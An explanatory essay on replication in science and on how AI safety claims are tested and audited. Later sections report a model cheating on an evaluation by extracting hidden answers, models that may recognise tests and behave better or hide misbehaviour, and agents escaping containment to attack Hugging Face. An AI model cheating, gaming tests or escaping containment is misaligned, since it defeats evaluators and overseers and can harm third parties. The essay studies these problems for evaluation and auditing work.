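| Camerer and colleagues, 2018 | 21 in social science | 62% |
| Errington and colleagues, 2021 | 97 in cancer biology | 43% |
| Tyner and colleagues, 2026 | 164 papers in social science | 49% |
| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026 | 45 in biomedicine | 20% |

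These rates can't be used to rank the fields, because each project chose its studies differently. Smaller fields have started their own projects. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* reports that 28% of studies replicated.

### Running the same data again

A reproduction uses the original data, so it should almost always succeed. The Institute for Replication, which organises economists and political scientists to check one another's papers, tested this on 110 articles from 2022 and 2023. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research (2026)* reports a success rate of 85%. The teams also tested whether results were "robust", meaning that they held up under other reasonable analyses of the same data, such as leaving out extreme cases. Of the estimates that had been significant, 72% stayed significant in the same direction. The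 share was only 45% when a team changed how it measured the outcome.

All 12 journals required authors to share data and code, and teams mostly chose which papers to replicate, so these rates are probably close to the best possible in economics and political science. More experienced teams found results to be less robust, which suggests that less experienced teams missed problems.

*The Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 248 studies. About 91% of teams said they could reproduce the paper, yet about 55% found some inconsistency, such as a coding error. Both can be true of the same paper because rerunning faulty code gives the same wrong number.

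SCORE checked a harder sample. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that the project checked 600 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, and that success was strongly related to transparency. Saunders's blog post *Half the Building Is Still Standing* gives the reproduction rate as 53.6%. One would expect a lower rate from older papers. In the 12 journals that the Institute for Replication studied, the share of papers with data and code attached rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021.

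### What counts as a successful replication

Significance in the same direction is only one way to define success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling each original study with its replication and testing whether the combined evidence was significant. This test is generous because the original result counts toward its own confirmation. The lowest rate came from checking whether the original effect fell inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the new data. A replication can fail this test even when both studies show an effect.

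A typical SCORE replication can count as a success or a failure, depending on the definition. The median original study had 206 participants and a correlation of 0.25, and the median replication had 545 participants and a correlation of 0.10. A correlation of 0.10 in 545 people is significant, so a pair with these values is a success by the usual definition. But the replication's confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes 0.25, so the pair is a failure by the strictest definition. The most useful summary seems to be that there probably is an effect and that the first study exaggerated it.

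van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested such definitions under the conditions of the SCORE data. They found that one original and one replication of typical size often contain too little information for a verdict. They preferred to combine each pair into a single estimate, with a correction for the fact that the original had been selected for being significant. The combined estimates lay much closer to the replication than to the original. Depending on the method, 59% to 81% of the pairs still gave evidence of some effect. On this reading, exaggeration was more common than complete error.

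Selection alone can produce that exaggeration. If a true correlation is 0.10 and each study has 206 people, a result is significant only if the observed correlation is at least about 0.14. Every significant study will therefore overstate the effect by more than a third, even if every researcher is honest.

The same arithmetic gives some support to people who blame failed replications on low power. Tyner and colleagues report a median power above 99%, but that is the power to detect an effect as large as the one in the original paper. A study of 545 people has only about a 65% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. Some of SCORE's failed replications therefore probably missed effects that are real but small. This only partly defends the original papers, because they had claimed large effects.

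Critics have also argued that replications fail because they change the original conditions. In 2016 Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues complained that some of the 2015 psychology replications differed badly from the originals. In one case, they said, the original researchers asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replicators asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Some changes are unavoidable. Tyner and colleagues ask whether someone repeating a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus should use Obama again or the current president. The answer depends on what the original claim was about, as philosophers of replication have argued.

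Many Labs 5 tested whether flawed designs had caused replications to fail. The project took ten of the 2015 replications whose designs had worried the original authors, had experts review improved versions, and ran both the old and the new designs in several laboratories with large samples. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old designs and 0.05 with the improved ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Better designs therefore made almost no difference in the cases where critics most expected one. Changed conditions may still explain other failures, especially in biology, but anyone who offers this explanation ought to name the condition and show that restoring it brings the effect back.

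*A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* examined 49 large projects and found that only 23 clearly defined "reproducibility".

### Data leakage in machine learning

Anyone with the code and data can rerun a machine learning experiment, because the experiment is a computer program. This makes machine learning seem easier to check than psychology, but a rerun does not reveal the most common serious error.

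Researchers train a model on one part of their data and test it on another. The test score is supposed to predict how well the model will do on new cases. Data leakage occurs when information from the test part gets into the training and makes the score too high. If some patients contribute several scans, for example, and scans of the same patient land in both parts, the model can score well by recognising patients instead of disease. Leakage can also happen when researchers fill in missing values with averages from the whole data set before splitting it.

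In 2023, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They also reanalysed studies that predict civil wars, several of which had claimed that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every one of those claims depended on leakage or a similar error. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

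Their count comes from papers that other researchers had already found to be faulty, so it doesn't measure how common leakage is. But these papers show that a result can be reproduced exactly even when the conclusion drawn from it is false. Finding leakage requires reading the code or testing the claim on new data.

In 2019 NeurIPS asked authors to complete a checklist on their methods and encouraged them to submit code. Nearly 75% of accepted papers came with code that year, up from less than half the year before. Code matters less when authors are willing to answer questions. Edward Raff tried to reproduce the results of 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code, and succeeded with 63.5%. When he got stuck and wrote to the authors, he succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors did not.

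### AI agents as replicators

Few papers get checked, mainly because checking one takes days or weeks of skilled work. Several groups have tested whether AI agents (language models that can run programs and work through a task in many steps) could do the checking instead.

CORE-Bench, which a Princeton group released in 2024, tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. The agent has to install the software, run it, and answer questions about the output. At first, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Kapoor, one of the designers, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 78%, or 95% after he corrected grading mistakes, and he declared the benchmark solved. The same model had scored only 42% with the benchmark's own agent software, so a low score may reflect the agent software more than the model.

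PaperBench, from OpenAI, is harder because the agent has to write the code from the text of the paper. It covers 20 machine-learning papers, divided into 8,316 small requirements. In April 2025, the best agent met about 21% of them by weight. On three of the papers, doctoral researchers reached 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for the best model. Models have improved considerably since, so these scores are mainly useful as a baseline.

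Neither benchmark measures how well an agent finds errors, which is what a checker is for. The Institute for Replication compared people and AI on this in a randomised study released in 2025. It assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that worked without AI, worked with AI help, or did little more than guide an AI. Teams without AI reproduced results about as often as teams with AI help, and far more often than teams that mainly guided an AI. They also found more major errors than either other group. The study used AI tools from 2024, so the comparison needs repeating with current ones.

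Agents can already help check large numbers of papers. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, built a workflow that fetches a paper's files, rebuilds its software environment, runs the code and compares the output with the published tables. They applied it to a sample of 384 studies from three leading political science journals. This kind of check would catch a table that does not match its code, but not data leakage, a poor measure or invented data. If journals could run it on every submission, referees would at least know whether the numbers came from the files.

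AI agents can't yet run laboratory experiments, such as the maze tests on rodents done in Brazilian laboratories, so they can replicate a study only when the new data come from a computer or an existing source.

### Reviewing the plan before the results

Replication finds exaggerated results after journals have published them. Registered reports are meant to prevent the selection of results that causes much of the exaggeration. The neuroscientist Chris Chambers introduced the format at the journal *Cortex* in 2013. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. Referees can ask for changes, and if they approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result. In a second review, referees check only whether the researchers followed their plan and whether the results support the conclusions.

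*The challenges of replication (2017)*, an editorial in *eLife*, describes how the cancer project followed this procedure. The journal told referees to ignore whether a replication had succeeded. According to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, the journal published plans for 29 papers, but the team submitted finished studies for only 18, despite the promise of publication. *eLife* accepted 17 of the 18.

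Registered reports seem to change what journals publish. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports were replications of doubtful findings, but the rate was still only 50% among the 30 that were not. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier ideas, so selective reporting may not explain the whole gap. But it is hard to believe that psychologists' hypotheses are right 96% of the time.

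Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to rate registered reports and comparable ordinary papers. The registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 measures. Their advantage was largest in the rigour of methods and analysis, and very small in novelty. The raters could often have recognised the format, and those who approve of it may have rated it generously. The ratings also measure how good a paper looks to an expert, which at NeurIPS did not reliably indicate anything else. A stronger test would randomly assign studies to the two kinds of review and then replicate them all.

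In September 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the most striking evidence for careful planning, a 2023 paper by John Protzko and colleagues. The paper reported that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects, with a replication rate of 86%, using large samples, open methods and preregistration (recording a plan in advance, but without a journal's review). Critics had found that the team did not preregister the analysis behind the main claim, although the paper said they had, and that the project had originally set out to study something else.

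## Can an AI system be shown to be safe?

The psychology and cancer findings that replicators tested had appeared in journals with some description of the methods, but most claims about the safety of AI systems are published outside journals. When a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a report on its tests of the model's abilities and risks. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of this testing still takes place inside the companies. The developer therefore often builds the test, runs it, judges the result and publishes the report without needing a journal editor's approval.

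According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, system cards can give little detail about how a developer reached its results. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) says the cards are also hard to compare, because companies run different tests, or the same test with different versions, tools and settings. A company can at least correct a card quickly. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and added a list of corrections two days later, including fixes to some figures that had named the wrong model.

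Anthropic writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than the one before, the new model has scored better on a set of tests that someone built, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

### Three kinds of claim

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) contains three kinds of safety claims. One is that the model lacks an ability. Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, the company's term for a level concerning novel chemical and biological weapons, and that the model is far from able to replace the company's research scientists.

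Another claim is that the model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not want, as "low". It reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model got the best scores so far on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios.

A developer can also claim that its safeguards stop people from misusing an ability the model does have. These safeguards include classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of getting around such safeguards. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in its cybersecurity testing of Opus 5.5.

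A developer that can't claim its model lacks a dangerous ability can argue instead that the model behaves well or that safeguards prevent misuse. Anthropic accepts that Opus 5.5 has the lower level of weapons ability, CB-1, which concerns weapons that are not novel, so it relies on safeguards there. For novel weapons, it relies mainly on the model being unable to do the work. As models improve, developers will be able to rule out fewer abilities and will have to depend more on good behaviour and safeguards. These are harder to test because behaviour changes with the setting and an attacker can choose the request most likely to get past a safeguard.

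### A trial that new models overtook

Careful experiments on what people can do with AI take a long time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that could be misused. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

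Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference to this main outcome, although leading models beat experts on written biology tests. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

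Hong and colleagues did find some signs that the models helped. They followed participants through 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, again with a wide range (0.74 to 2.62).

The researchers posted their manuscript on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session, without waiting for peer review. Developers release models much faster than this. Anthropic alone published at least four system cards for new models between 9 June and 22 September 2026. If a journal took another six months to review a manuscript like this, it would publish results about models that developers had already replaced.

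A clear finding that mid-2025 models helped beginners a great deal would have stayed relevant for longer, because later models would almost certainly help them too. The failure to find much help is only weak evidence about a model released a year later.

### One success and 300 passes

A single test of an AI system, like a single trial of Boyle's pump, can prove that an ability or fault exists, but not that it is absent. When Anthropic asked Opus 5.5 to cut the loading times of a web app, it succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts. The first success proved that it could do the task, and the other attempts showed how reliably it could do so.

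A series of clean runs does put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A model that failed at that rate would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

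The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the tester needs a reason beyond the clean runs to think so. Suppose she starts out treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean runs, her probability that the next m will also be clean should be (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 clean runs, this is about 50% for the next 300 and 0.03% for the next million. If she is worried that a model might send a file to an outsider, learning that its computer has no network connection should reassure her more than another thousand clean runs.

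The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. If the tester repeats 20 scenarios 15 times each, and the model always responds to the same scenario in the same way, her 300 runs count as only 20 and the bound rises to about 14%.

The tests must also resemble real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Anthropic recommends testing whole conversations because users can extract harmful information by escalating gradually. In its example, as Kumari describes it, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a well-off partner. Each question may look harmless on its own, so a test of single questions could miss the problem.

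People who attack safeguards are even less like typical users. Suppose one request in 10,000 gets past a classifier. A test with 300 random requests would miss the weakness 97% of the time, but an attacker who automated 30,000 different attempts would have a 95% chance of finding it.

### Effort, software and scoring

A model may fail a test of ability because the tester didn't try hard enough to bring out the most it can do, an effort called elicitation. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners got useful step-by-step help from a model with one task but struggled to get accurate answers on a harder one. Although the trial fairly tested what beginners achieve with a model, it was a poor test of what the model could do for a skilled user.

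Outside testers often have too little time to draw out a model's abilities well. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model but got four, according to NPR. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent test often needs at least 20. A poor result in a four-day test is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested.

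Results also depend on the harness, the program that gives a model its test questions, keeps track of its work and collects its answers. On CORE-Bench, the test of whether AI agents can reproduce papers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with one harness and 78% with another. A tester who had only the first harness would have badly underestimated the model.

Developers sometimes assume that results carry over from one setting to another. OpenAI generally treats its safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computation running in parallel. It tests the Pro version separately where it thinks the setting could affect the results. This saves work, but the CORE-Bench scores suggest that developers need to check such assumptions. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that even the order of the options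 in a multiple-choice test can change results.

Evaluators must also choose how to score a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

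| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based that judgment largely on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, rather than on its own measurement.

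How to score a run in which a model cheats depends on the claim being tested. If the model got hold of answers its testers meant to hide, the run is important evidence about its behaviour and the controls around it, but it doesn't prove that the model can do the task it was given.

A score can also measure the wrong thing. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do very well on a test of refusals, but it would fail a person in crisis. Companies increasingly use other AI models to grade answers, and Kumari reports that these models may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning.

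### Models that recognise a test

The French commissioners of 1784 could separate the effects of magnetism from the effects of belief only because their subjects did not know when anyone was magnetising them. A test of a model's behaviour has a similar requirement, because a model that recognises it is in a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

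A developer can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, but this misses any awareness that the model doesn't put into words. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's findings on the model of that name, released in February 2026. The model was less likely than its predecessor to mention that it was being tested, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. The blogger agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting results much, and predicted that later models would recognise tests better and mention them less.

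More recent evidence does not ease this concern. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its own argument the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. In an open statement quoted by NPR, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

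Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 30 of 300 clean runs are then evidence of how it behaves when it does not detect a test, and the upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use rises from the 1% calculated earlier to about 9.5%. If it recognises every test, the clean runs put no upper bound on that rate.

METR found some reassurance in Sol's bad behaviour. The model had cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed other incidents and told METR about them, so METR thought more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. That seems right, since a well-behaved model and a model that hides its misbehaviour would both give clean results, which makes those results weaker evidence of safety if models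 are good at hiding. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't distinguish the two, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Tests that nobody else can repeat

Boyle's readers could at least try to build a pump from his description, but nobody can rebuild a commercial AI model from its system card. Anyone repeating a test needs the developer to supply the same model, which the developer may have changed or withdrawn. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) points out that outsiders can't confirm that the system they use is the one the company tested, or that the published transcript is complete.

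Safeguards can change even when the model stays the same. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with what it called a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms. Anyone who attacks the safeguards after Anthropic narrows that margin will be testing a different system from the one described in the card. To replicate the trial by Hong and colleagues, someone would have to get mid-2025 models from three companies, again with the safety classifiers off.

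Some methods are also too dangerous to publish in full. A detailed account of a biological test might reveal which steps in making a weapon are hardest and how to get help with them, and a complete description of a jailbreak is a set of instructions for using it. Boyle wanted his reports to contain enough detail for readers to picture the experiment, but a responsible developer sometimes has to leave such detail out.

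Companies have a second reason to leave things out. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It now shows more of this information to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions. In November METR reported on how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", partly for commercial reasons and partly to avoid helping others go faster, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. Readers can't tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company.

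### What testing can still do

The case that testing cannot establish safety is strong. AI companies and outside evaluators both told NPR that current methods are far from enough to ensure that systems always behave as people intend. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that testing a whole system, or several systems together, involves many more sources of variation than testing a model alone. "It's a mess," she said. A developer cannot test every situation in advance, and the tests it does run may be unreliable if the model recognises them as tests.

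Tests are much better at refuting safety claims than at proving them. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk from its model Claude Opus 5 as "very low". By September, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it had raised its rating of that kind of risk to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. A few observed failures outweighed many good results. Anthropic also reported in the Opus 5.5 card that the model, when tested as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

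Searching for failures is a harder test than sampling typical requests. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as all of them combined. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the rewards programmes that had tested its biological weapons classifiers since April.

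Two separate searches can also give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose one search finds 20 weaknesses and another finds 30, with 15 in common. The second search found three quarters of the weaknesses the first one found. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 30 are three quarters of the total, which would be 40. Together the searches found 35, so five would remain. The real number is probably higher, because a weakness that is hard for one search to find is likely to be hard for the other.

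Testing can support some broader conclusions about behaviour. Mallen told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that today's systems do not cheat on tasks to serve a long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, called evaluation results some of the best available evidence on the safety of AI models.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has to combine test results with other evidence. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report takes a similar form, with eight numbered claims. Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to pervade their behaviour, and that its precautions would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did.

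A step-by-step argument that an AI system is safe is better than a list of test scores because critics can challenge each step. But one hidden fault may undermine several steps, just as one leak in Boyle's air pump could mislead everyone who witnessed the experiment. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, may be such a fault, because it could make tests of hidden abilities and tests of good behaviour misleading at the same time.

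### A claim about new weapons

Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2 illustrates how hard a safety claim is to check. Anthropic gives two main reasons in the card's summary: Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic argues that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

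So the claim about Opus 5.5 depends heavily on the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1. It also depends on where Anthropic draws the line, just as "empty" in Boyle's experiments could only mean containing less than some stated amount of air. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, Anthropic's old definition concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet the new one, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model can more easily fall short of a more demanding definition.

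A witness who watched the model give experts poor advice still wouldn't know whether it would have done better with different instructions or more time. She would learn more by trying to disprove Anthropic's claim, which would require enough expertise to recognise good advice, a version of the model without safeguards, and the freedom to choose the tasks. If the model clearly performed at the level of a leading specialist across those tasks, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

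A referee would need a full account of the tests, including any details that Anthropic judged too dangerous to print. He would ask how many experts took part, how long the model was allowed to work, and whether Anthropic had decided beforehand what result would count as reaching CB-2. If the model failed to improve on "several" disqualifying weaknesses, it may have improved on others, and he might also ask how many could disappear before Anthropic changed its answer.

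A replicator would need the same model without safeguards, a secure place to work and a new group of experts. She should write some new tasks, because repeating Anthropic's would also repeat any flaws in them. She could not test the claim directly, since no responsible researcher would develop a new weapon to see whether a model helped. She would have to use safer substitute tasks and persuade others that they were similar enough to the real work. A trial with beginners, like the one by Hong and colleagues, would not be similar enough, because CB-2 concerns work that only specialists can do. METR's test of Opus 5.5 is not a replication either, because it dealt with AI research, and METR (2026) states that it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

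An auditor would need the records behind the card, including transcripts, the experts' scores and every run that Anthropic left out, along with evidence that the tested model was the one it released. The auditor could then look for a run in which the model did much better than the published results suggest. If the auditor found none, and the records were complete, the auditor could confirm that these experts, in the time they had, did not get the model to do a leading specialist's work.

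## Outside evaluators and auditors of AI developers, 2020–2026

Anyone who wants to audit Anthropic's claim about Opus 5.5 and novel weapons needs records that only Anthropic can supply. Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors addressed this kind of problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published in April 2020. AI companies had issued many statements of ethical principle, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and his co-authors wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", ones that evidence could show to be false. They proposed ten ways to support such claims, including rewards for people who find faults and better measurement of computing power. One of the ten concerned third-party auditing, but there they recommended only that a task force study how to conduct and fund it.

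By January 2026 Brundage had moved to AVERI, an institute that works on verifying AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) made the idea more definite. They defined an audit as a rigorous check by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor would verify the developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal covers companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. They wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, and that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers.

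### What the auditor gets to see

An outside evaluator with "black-box" access can only send a model questions and read the answers, though the developer may also let her switch off the safety classifiers, try several versions of the model, or read the reasoning it writes out before answering. "White-box" access opens up the whole model, including its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its responses. The evaluator can then retrain the model to see whether hidden abilities emerge, or look inside it for signs that it is performing badly on purpose. "Gray-box" access falls between the two.

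An auditor with complete access to a model still learns little about the company that developed it. To assess the company, auditors need incident reports, records of who approved a release, and an account of how the company used its computing power, which might expose an undisclosed training run. They also need to talk to staff, because employees "help you find your blind spots", as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

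Without this wider view, an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. The auditor may test the public product while a riskier model runs inside the company, or the company may relax a filter after the audit ends. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry them out as part of a larger program. Even excellent safeguards on a product don't protect against a thief who can copy the weights and run the model without them.

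### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with its own limits.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries and some documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out; anything the company hides |
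| AAL-2 | Months; some internals, logs and staff interviews | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models, records and staff | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
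| AAL-4 | Continuous; full access and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways of cheating |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, she largely accepts what the company tells her. At AAL-2, she relies on evidence she gathers herself but still assumes that the company isn't deceiving her. At AAL-4, she no longer assumes this, and Brundage and colleagues think such an audit might be strong enough to check whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement. An AAL-4 audit would depend partly on tamper-evident records that computers can check.

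In January 2026 the paper's many contributors considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought the two higher levels might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. These are guesses, and several contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing.

A three-week test can prove that a dangerous ability exists, so an auditor needs a high level mainly to support reassuring conclusions.

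### Reviewing a safety case

When a developer writes out its argument that a system is safe, outsiders can review the argument as well as the system. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's reports. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report. METR summarised Anthropic's argument and the passages withheld from the public, then judged whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous. It thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but that some parts would benefit from more analysis.

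A second review covered the risks from AI that automates research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. Because Anthropic planned to change the report, METR also reviewed the expected changes and promised to publish again if the final version differed in important ways.

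METR's role here resembles a referee's, except that METR can question the authors and publishes its report under its own name. In 1831, William Whewell wanted referees to publish their reports this way. METR cannot stop a release, and a reviewer who reads a company's summary of its tests depends on whoever wrote it. Brundage and colleagues count METR's first review of this kind, from October 2025, among the earliest AAL-1 audits. They say auditors at AAL-2 should verify most or all of the safety case themselves.

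Few reviewers are competent to judge a whole case. SecureBio is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This seems sensible, provided that someone also checks how the chapters fit together.

### Governments, rivals and an investigation

Government institutes had tested models before most of these reviews. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two new weaknesses. CAISI's experts first thought that an attacker could not exploit the weaknesses, but after more analysis they found a way that worked about half the time. With less time, they might have reported the weaknesses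 as harmless.

These tests can lead a developer to fix faults, but under a voluntary agreement it can still release the model anyway. In April 2026, Hashim argued in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer should decide whether a model is safe to release.

In the summer of 2025, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. A competitor has the skill and a motive to find faults, but it also has a motive to be lenient if the other company will soon publish results about its models in return. This kind of testing is therefore not independent verification.

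METR ran a broader exercise in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

The best-known investigation followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to examine what the agents had done, and two METR employees and a contractor did the work, according to CNBC (2026). METR, which does not accept payment for such assessments, published its "brief independent investigation" on 26 August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, a count an outsider could hardly have made without OpenAI's records.

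Three people working for a few weeks could explain an incident that OpenAI already knew about, but they could not easily tell how many others the company had missed. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models work against their developers, concluded instead in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Outsiders had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, and the trouble at Hugging Face began much earlier in development.

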